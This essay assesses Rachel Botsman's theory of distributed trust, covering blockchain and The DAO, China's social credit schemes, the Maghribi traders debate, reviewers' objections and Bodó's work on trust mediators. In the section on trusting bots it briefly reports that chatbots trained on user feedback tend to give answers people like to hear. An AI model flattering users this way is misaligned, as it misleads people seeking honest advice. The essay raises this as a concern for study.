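Botsman says it is "rubbish" to call blockchain a trustless system. Becker and Bodó's *Trust in blockchain-based systems*, a review of the academic literature, found scholars divided. Some hold that people can now deal with each other without interpersonal trust, while others hold that trust has moved to miners, software developers and new intermediaries such as exchanges. Becker and Bodó point out that the two sides often mean different things by trust, and that many of the works they reviewed don't define it.

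The first view has some merit. Ben can sell his car to a stranger without a bank and check the record himself. Ethereum's dissenters could also leave and take a copy of the whole ledger with them, which a bank's customers can't do.

The second view fits the events of 2016 better. The DAO's investors had trusted the programmers to write sound code, and then needed developers, miners and exchanges to rescue them. Even a faultless smart contract often relies on someone outside it. Becker and Bodó mention "oracles", which feed a contract information about the world. Botsman's Wimbledon contract would need an oracle to report who won, and a dishonest one could send the winnings to the wrong person.

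The DAO's investors were also worse placed than Tesco's customers in that no company had clearly promised to cover their losses. They recovered their money because enough influential people agreed to rewrite the blockchain's record. Victims of a smaller theft might not have found as much support.

### China's Social Credit System

Botsman's chapter on ratings describes a Chinese government plan, summarised in The American Spectator's *A Chinese Social Media Credit System for Us All*, for a nationwide system that by 2020 would rate every individual, business and official. The Washington Examiner's *In Us We Trust?* quotes her description of it as "social control dressed up in some points-reward system". She told Futures Podcast that a score would be "absolutely mandatory" for every citizen by 2020.

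No such universal score appeared. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* describes a loose collection of schemes, most of which don't use scores. Their main tool is the blacklist, on which officials put people and companies that have seriously broken the law or defied the courts. At least ten million people are on one, about nine million of them for refusing to obey a court judgment.

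Botsman said China had stopped more than six million people from flying "because they had low trust scores". The travel bans are real, but they come from blacklists rather than scores. She also described a score that rises when someone buys nappies and falls when he plays video games. That example comes from Sesame Credit, a voluntary scheme that an Alibaba subsidiary launched in 2015. A user's friends accounted for 5 per cent of the score. China's central bank disliked Alibaba being the assessor, lender, payment service and marketplace at once, and in 2017 it refused Sesame Credit a licence.

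Some cities did score their residents, and Botsman's description is much closer to the truth for them. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* counts 19 such cities out of about 330. It summarises a study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas of one of them, a city of a million people that they call Meritown. Every adult there started with 1,000 points and gained or lost them under 389 rules. Residents with the best scores got discounts on heating, while the police monitored those with the worst.

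Meritown's points system could produce absurd results. A resident lost 50 points for abusing a family member and could earn them back with 300 hours of volunteering. Two-thirds of the severe political offences involved petitioning the local government, which is legal in China, though officials often discourage it.

Chinese legal scholars objected to such schemes, and the central government restricted the schemes. In 2019 it ordered cities to use points only for rewards, and at the end of 2020, the year when the national score had been expected, it began a wider crackdown. Rongcheng, the best-known pilot, made its scheme voluntary. German journalists who visited in 2024 found that people no longer cared about collecting points.

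China's government is still developing its social credit system. China Briefing's *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* reports that in March 2025 it issued 23 measures, which include more uniform rules for companies, public bodies and individuals. The law firm CMS describes rules on how people can repair their credit, which have been in force since April 2026. However, NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed the national law as "not yet enacted" in January 2026. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) reports a Chinese legal scholar's concern that artificial intelligence could make the system a means of mass surveillance.

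Botsman was wrong about a universal score in China's social credit system but right that the punishments could be out of proportion. Courts blacklisted some companies over unpaid fines of just 500 yuan and banned their executives from flying. Her example is an odd fit for distributed trust because officials did the judging. It better shows that a government can borrow the tools that guests and hosts use on Airbnb.

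### Trusting bots

Botsman told Futures Podcast that people are usually alarmed by the idea of trusting a bot, although they already let Netflix and Amazon choose things for them. She sees promise in programs that could judge more logically than people do. But she argues in her article on accountability that people have tended to trust new technology too much.

One reason is that users often can't see what a program is doing. Botsman cites a University of Illinois survey in which 62 per cent of Facebook users didn't know that the company manipulated their news feed. She concludes that more than a billion people were unaware of it, which assumes that the respondents were typical of users worldwide.

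The wish to save time can also make it harder to tell who is answerable. A company may require a recruiter to review a program's assessment of each candidate, or a doctor to confirm a program's diagnosis. Botsman doubts that such rules work, because people will tend to save time by accepting the program's recommendation. The review then becomes a formality, and it is unclear whether the doctor or the software's maker should answer for a mistake.

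In her introduction, Botsman also asks whether a habit of trusting machines makes it harder to build trusting relationships with people. Chatbots have made this question more pressing than it was in 2017. In *Trust*, an August 2026 article from Wits University in Johannesburg, lecturer Martin Bekker says many of his students take relationship advice from a chatbot instead of a friend, counsellor or therapist. His colleague Steven James explains that developers train chatbots on users' feedback, which rewards answers that people like to hear.

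A friend who hears about a quarrel may disagree, and may later ask for advice in return. Someone who always asks a chatbot instead misses both, so Botsman's worry is reasonable. But the psychologist Sumaya Laher says in the same article that people value the anonymity of chatbots, especially where there is stigma. Some of them might otherwise have told nobody. We can't tell from Bekker's remark about his students which effect is larger. Researchers would need to follow people over time to see whether those who confide in chatbots come to confide less in friends.

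### Is the trust pause enough?

In a passage quoted in The American Spectator, Botsman concedes that distributed trust seems to lead "back to centralized power", and she names Facebook, Amazon and Alibaba as leading examples. In her introduction, she also says that internet giants are pulling some of the "invisible reins".

Botsman's own experience suggests one reason why this happens. She had a good reputation on Airbnb but couldn't take it to Kid & Coe, a rival site for families, where she would have had to start from nothing. The more reviews hosts collect, the more they lose by leaving, and the more power the platform has over them. Botsman once hoped people would carry their ratings between sites on a "reputation dashboard". She now calls herself naive, because companies don't want to release the data and because old mistakes could follow people for life.

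The book ends with a different remedy, the trust pause. Botsman asks readers to "stop and think before we automatically click, swipe, share and accept", and to consider whether the person, information or thing deserves their trust. She told Futures Podcast that her hope lies in individual accountability, with people no longer blaming only institutions and technology companies.

The pause is good advice when a person can find out what she needs to know and has a real choice. Someone who gets medical advice from a chatbot can check it with a doctor before acting on it. A reader can look for the source of a startling story before sharing it.

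It would have done much less for the people in Botsman's main cases. Uber's passengers could have paused and still got into the car, because the driver had clean background checks and five stars. Most of The DAO's investors couldn't have found a flaw its programmers had missed. A resident of Meritown had a score whether she accepted it or not. Most users don't understand even the terms they accept with a click, and Michele van Eck, a law professor at Wits, says half of lawyers don't either.

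Pausing also does little to reduce a platform's power if the user has nowhere else to go. A host with 200 reviews may think hard about Airbnb's new terms, decide they are unfair and still accept them, because she would lose her reviews if she left.

Botsman offers a better remedy in her chapter on accountability. She notes that traffic lights, road lanes and seat belts came decades after the car, and argues that the "trust economy" needs similar checks much sooner. Governments and manufacturers had to provide most of those road safety measures, however carefully people drove. For platforms, the equivalents would include the kind of liability for harm that Uber now faces, and a right for users to take their reviews with them when they leave.

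## What did reviewers and scholars say, and are their objections sound?

Rebecca MacKinnon, who reviewed *Who Can You Trust?* for the Washington Post, also wanted better rules. She called the book "a timely and accessible framework" for understanding trust. In a longer extract on the website of the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, she added that everyone has a part in "reforming or creating new mechanisms necessary for accountable governance".

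Most other reviewers were favourable too. Kirkus Reviews (2017), which reviews books before publication, called the book "sharp, thoughtful, sometimes-surprising". Philip Delves Broughton wrote in the Wall Street Journal that Botsman had found "a fascinating way of interpreting technological change".

The publisher's page for Botsman's book carries that line and many like it, and publishers naturally pick the kindest ones. It quotes The American Spectator as saying "Witty... reveals some deep truths". The ellipsis omits the reviewer's mild complaint about tone, that the book "might be a bit too perky for some". His bigger reservation was that reputation is a sound basis for trust but "extremely difficult to evaluate". The page also quotes Nick Shapiro, then Airbnb's head of trust and risk management, calling the book "an absolute must-read". Botsman discusses Airbnb at length in the book.

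Reviewers for human resources managers looked for lessons about the workplace. In *Book review* for the site HRZone, Wadia gave the book 4.5 out of 5. In *Book review* for the professional body CIPD, Twomey cited the writer Margaret Heffernan's claim that 85 per cent of staff won't speak up about problems at work. He blamed such silence for disasters including Enron and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle, and urged leaders to protect people who raise concerns. That is good advice about trust in bosses, but an employer could follow it without believing that a third era of trust has begun.

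### Is trust between strangers new?

Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society at Arizona State University, does not believe Botsman's theory. In his review for the Washington Examiner, he makes fun of her metaphors and of terms she coined, such as "trust scar" and "trust blocker", but he also raises the most serious objections of any reviewer.

Botsman describes trust between strangers as "a once unthinkable form of trust". Sarewitz replies that all commerce beyond barter has needed it. Notaries, standard weights, paper money and railways each allowed more people to trade with strangers. He cites Francis Spufford's novel *Golden Hill*, in which a man lands in New York in 1746 with a note for £1,000. Nobody can tell whether the note is good, because confirmation has to cross the Atlantic by ship. The telegraph later solved that problem. Sarewitz grants that the scale and variety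 of internet commerce are extraordinary, but he thinks it "bizarre" to explain them by a shift in trust.

His examples weaken Botsman's three-era account less than he supposes. Notaries and paper money belong to her institutional era, and she agrees that institutions let strangers trade. The examples do show that "once unthinkable" is wrong. They also raise the awkward question of why Airbnb doesn't simply belong on the same list, since it helps to vouch for a host much as a notary vouches for a signature.

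Botsman could answer that Airbnb guests rely on other guests' reports, while a merchant at the notary's relies on an official. That difference is real, but the merchants in her first chapter already relied on each other's reports nine hundred years before Airbnb.

### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants who did business around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Egypt who shipped goods to Sicily needed an agent there to sell them. The agent could run off with the goods, or sell them for 50 dinars and report 40, and the merchant was too far away to check.

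Avner Greif, an economic historian at Stanford, proposed a solution to this puzzle in a 1989 article, *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*. His evidence comes from the Cairo Geniza, a collection of papers that a Jewish community left in its synagogue. Greif argues that the traders formed a "coalition" whose members wrote to each other about how agents behaved and stopped employing any agent who cheated one of them.

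A made-up example shows why it matters that every merchant drops a dishonest agent. Suppose an agent works for ten merchants, earns 5 dinars a year from each, and can steal 60 dinars from one of them. If only the victim drops him, he loses 5 dinars a year, so the stolen money covers his losses for twelve years. If all ten drop him, he loses 50 dinars a year and is worse off within fifteen months than if he had stayed honest.

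Greif discusses the case of Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem, who was accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money. Abūn complained in a letter that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been", and that his correspondent was ashamed to hear from him. Greif quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg, who found that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his circle of associates. So gossip could harm someone even after he had answered the charge, much as Botsman fears that a single mistake online could follow a person for life.

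Greif contrasts the Maghribis with the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa. He argues that a cheated Genoese merchant stopped employing the agent and could go to court, but other merchants did not boycott the agent.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, reject this account, arguing that the Maghribis used courts to enforce agreements with agents and that no closed coalition existed. Some traders had a helpful network of trusted associates, but it had no clear membership. In their view, the Maghribis combined reputation with law much as European merchants did.

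Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, answered that he had always accepted that the traders went to court for various purposes, but he disputes that courts were what kept distant agents honest. By his count, all the works his critics cite contain at most four legal disputes between Maghribis over agents. In the main published collection of 745 documents, at most six are court papers from such disputes, but about 15 per cent of what the merchants wrote in their letters concerned other traders' behaviour.

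Some of the argument is about the meaning of single words. Edwards and Ogilvie took Abūn's letter as evidence of a legal case because the English translation mentions a "court". Greif replies that the original word is *majlis*, which could mean any place where people gathered, including a courtyard or a reception hall.

Edwards and Ogilvie make a fair point about the sources. Papers in Hebrew script were more likely to end up in the synagogue's store than the records of Muslim courts, which were in Arabic script. Greif notes that many papers in Arabic script did end up there, but nobody knows how many did not. In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, he also points out that in 2008 his critics called the legal system the traders' main way of enforcing contracts, but by 2012 they thought the evidence was too thin to say how much it mattered.

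Another reason for caution about the counts is that a merchant's threat to sue may keep an agent honest without producing a lawsuit, so a small number of cases doesn't prove that courts were unimportant. Greif replies that useful institutions tend to leave records, as in Genoa, where merchants left tens of thousands of notarised contracts with agents. On balance, his argument about what the traders mostly relied on is stronger. Bernstein (2019) gives him some support in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*. She studied more than 200 Maghribi letters and concluded that reputation might have sustained this trade with little or no help from public courts. She describes the traders as forming tight local clusters, with a few links between them along which news could travel. Goldberg (2012), in her book on the Geniza merchants, describes them using both gossip and legal mechanisms.

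Whoever is right, Botsman's three kinds of trust do not correspond to three historical periods. If Greif is right, merchants in the eleventh century were judging distant agents by other people's written reports, which is most of what an Airbnb guest does when she reads reviews. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, merchants used reputation and courts together, and this was ordinary practice in Europe too.

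Botsman's main qualification is that older kinds of trust can survive a shift, but that doesn't explain why something close to the newest kind appeared so early.

Botsman could fairly reply that the Maghribis were hardly strangers, since they shared a religion and, on Greif's account, a common idea of how an agent should behave. Anyone with a telephone can join Airbnb, and its members may have nothing in common. Sarewitz is right that judging people one has never met is an old practice, but companies have opened it to far more people, as Botsman says. Companies also now run it. No one owned the Maghribis' letters, whereas Airbnb owns the site, decides which reviews appear and can expel a member.

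### Do strangers need institutions in order to trust?

Sarewitz bases his next objection on *How Institutions Think*, by the anthropologist Mary Douglas. By his account, she argues that trust "worthy of the name" can't come from "mutual convenience in multiple transactions"; people first need a "sameness" of understanding, which institutions supply by giving them stable ideas to share. He concludes that Botsman "has everything backwards", because she expects online commerce to create the trust that a society depends on.

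Douglas's point about sameness is about shared understanding. If it were about similar people, the evidence would count against the argument. In the investment game that Abrahao and colleagues ran with Airbnb users, players put more money into well-rated strangers who were unlike them than into people like themselves. But all the players understood what a star rating meant, because they had learned it from Airbnb. A passenger and a driver on BlaBlaCar likewise share ideas about what a no-show is and when it deserves one star, because the company set up a system in which those ideas matter.

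The Maghribis also fit Douglas's argument quite well. Gossip about a dishonest agent is useful only if the people who hear it agree on what dishonesty is. Greif thinks reputation did most of the enforcing, but he writes that courts helped define what counted as cheating and made it public when it happened.

So the objection holds against the idea that trust on platforms works without institutions, but it doesn't show that such trust isn't real. BlaBlaCar passengers do get into strangers' cars, mostly without regret, and it would be odd not to call this trust just because a company taught them the rules. Sarewitz thinks Botsman believes the habit spreads beyond the site, but there is little evidence that it does.

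Botsman writes that ethics, rather than technology or economics, will matter most for trust in the years ahead. In his last objection, Sarewitz asks where people are supposed to debate and settle ethical questions, if not in the institutions "she seems so willing to consign to obsolescence".

This is unfair to what she wrote. In her introduction, Botsman allows that older forms of trust may survive, denies that distributed trust is simply "a new, idealistic flavour of techno libertarianism", and warns of discrimination, theft and even death. She also calls for the platform equivalent of traffic lights and seat belts, which assumes that somebody will be around to require them. Still, she left herself open to Sarewitz's criticism. She says institutional trust "wasn't designed for the digital age" and repeats "it wasn't designed for" several times over the next few paragraphs, without saying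 what a better design would be.

Sarewitz also goes too far if he means that only established institutions can settle ethical questions. Ethereum's users decided without a court to undo the theft from The DAO, and those who disagreed could keep their own version of the blockchain. An Uber passenger whose driver assaults her has no such option. Juries and arbitrators have had to decide what the company owes her, so Sarewitz is right that established institutions decide the cases that matter most. MacKinnon, who liked the book, reached a similar conclusion when she called for accountable governance.

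### Who vouches for the platform?

In *Mediated trust* (2021), Balázs Bodó, who studies technology and law at the University of Amsterdam, examines the role of the intermediary company. He uses the term "trust mediators" for technologies that help people trust each other, including platforms, blockchains and programs that recommend or decide things. He cites Botsman's book as one of several that concentrate on how technology helps individuals trust strangers, whereas he asks why anyone should trust the technology itself.

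Bodó starts from the claim that people can rely on institutions largely because other institutions distrust them. A saver doesn't need to inspect her bank because auditors and regulators do, insurance covers some of her losses, and she can sue. Many digital companies developed outside these checks, and some deliberately resisted them.

He then asks what a user would need to know before trusting a mediator. She would want to know that it is competent, but the software changes constantly and treats each user differently, so her past experience and her neighbour's are weak evidence of how it will treat her next. She would also want to know that the company cares about her interests. It knows far more about her than she knows about it, and shareholders, advertisers and governments all have more power over it than she does. Finally, she would want it to share her values. A company that operates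 in dozens of countries can't share everyone's values, and many such companies set out to overturn existing norms.

Bodó concludes that at best nobody can establish whether these mediators deserve trust, and at worst there is no reason to trust them. In *The commodification of trust* (2021), a short piece for the London School of Economics, he argues that we should make them more trustworthy or, if that is impossible, stop using them.

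Botsman also separates trust from trustworthiness, so she and Bodó agree on more than they first seem to. They disagree about who should check whether trust is deserved. In Botsman's trust stack, users come to trust the platform before they trust a driver or a host, and her trust pause leaves that check to them. Bodó thinks users can't find out, even if they pause to ask. He wants companies to adopt clear rules and fair ways to appeal, and to answer to regulators and courts where they operate.

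Bodó's "impossible" is too strong. Economists measured discrimination on Airbnb from outside by writing to hosts under invented names, and a buyer can see whether Alipay returns her money. Bodó also left out of the article the company case studies behind his argument, so it is hard to judge how well his general claims fit any one firm. But outsiders have checked only occasionally, and often after the harm was done. On the main disagreement, Bodó is more convincing than Botsman, and her own cases support him, including that of Evolution, whose operators vanished.

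In *Governance by trust mediators in the digital society*, Bodó, Weigl and Araujo (2026) make the question easier to investigate. They review research on six areas of life and ask which risks mediators absorb, pass on to others or create. For example, Airbnb's insurance takes some of the risk off hosts, while Uber's claim to be only a technology company would have left passengers with more risk.

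### What Botsman says now

Botsman returned to the subject in a 2024 audiobook, *How to Trust and Be Trusted*. When she discussed it with TED in March 2025, she spent much of the time on friendships, hiring and life at work. She said people make bad hiring decisions when they are under pressure and see what they want to see, because "speed really is the enemy of trust".

Botsman has kept her main theory that trust used to flow upwards and now moves sideways, and that people trust differently rather than less. She has added a distinction between trusting a "who" and trusting a "what". She says it has become hard to tell whether people are dealing with a person, an algorithm or something an algorithm made, and, in the last two cases, who is behind it. That last question is close to Bodó's.

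Botsman's interviewer, Chris Duffy, remembered staying with strangers for free through couch-surfing sites, and wondered what happened to trust once people started paying through Airbnb. Botsman said that trust became less personal and more transactional, but that making it commercial often lets it grow. The company adds mechanisms that stop people doing harm and a safety net for when something goes wrong, as Sarewitz could have said notaries do.

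The biggest change is in how Botsman describes the burden on individuals. Duffy lived in Los Angeles, where wildfires had just destroyed many homes. To find out whether the air was safe, he asked his friends what they were doing, then watched an online seminar with six experts, who disagreed. Botsman took this as an example of the shift. She said most people no longer automatically look up to experts. Instead, she said, they collect fragments from friends and social media and have to filter them alone, which they do badly because they look for confirmation of what they want to believe. "We shouldn't ever be the filter of factual information," she said.

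Her claim about experts is doubtful, given how many people in Edelman's latest survey trusted scientists. Duffy trusted them too, but they disagreed with each other. Her point about the burden is sound, and it counts against the trust pause. She now thinks people are poor judges of facts, yet she still advises them to ask themselves why they want to believe something and to look for evidence against it. That might stop a keen runner from talking himself into a run through the smoke, but it wouldn't have told Duffy whether the air was safe. He said the official air quality index didn't measure wildfire ash, and he needed somebody to go out and measure it.
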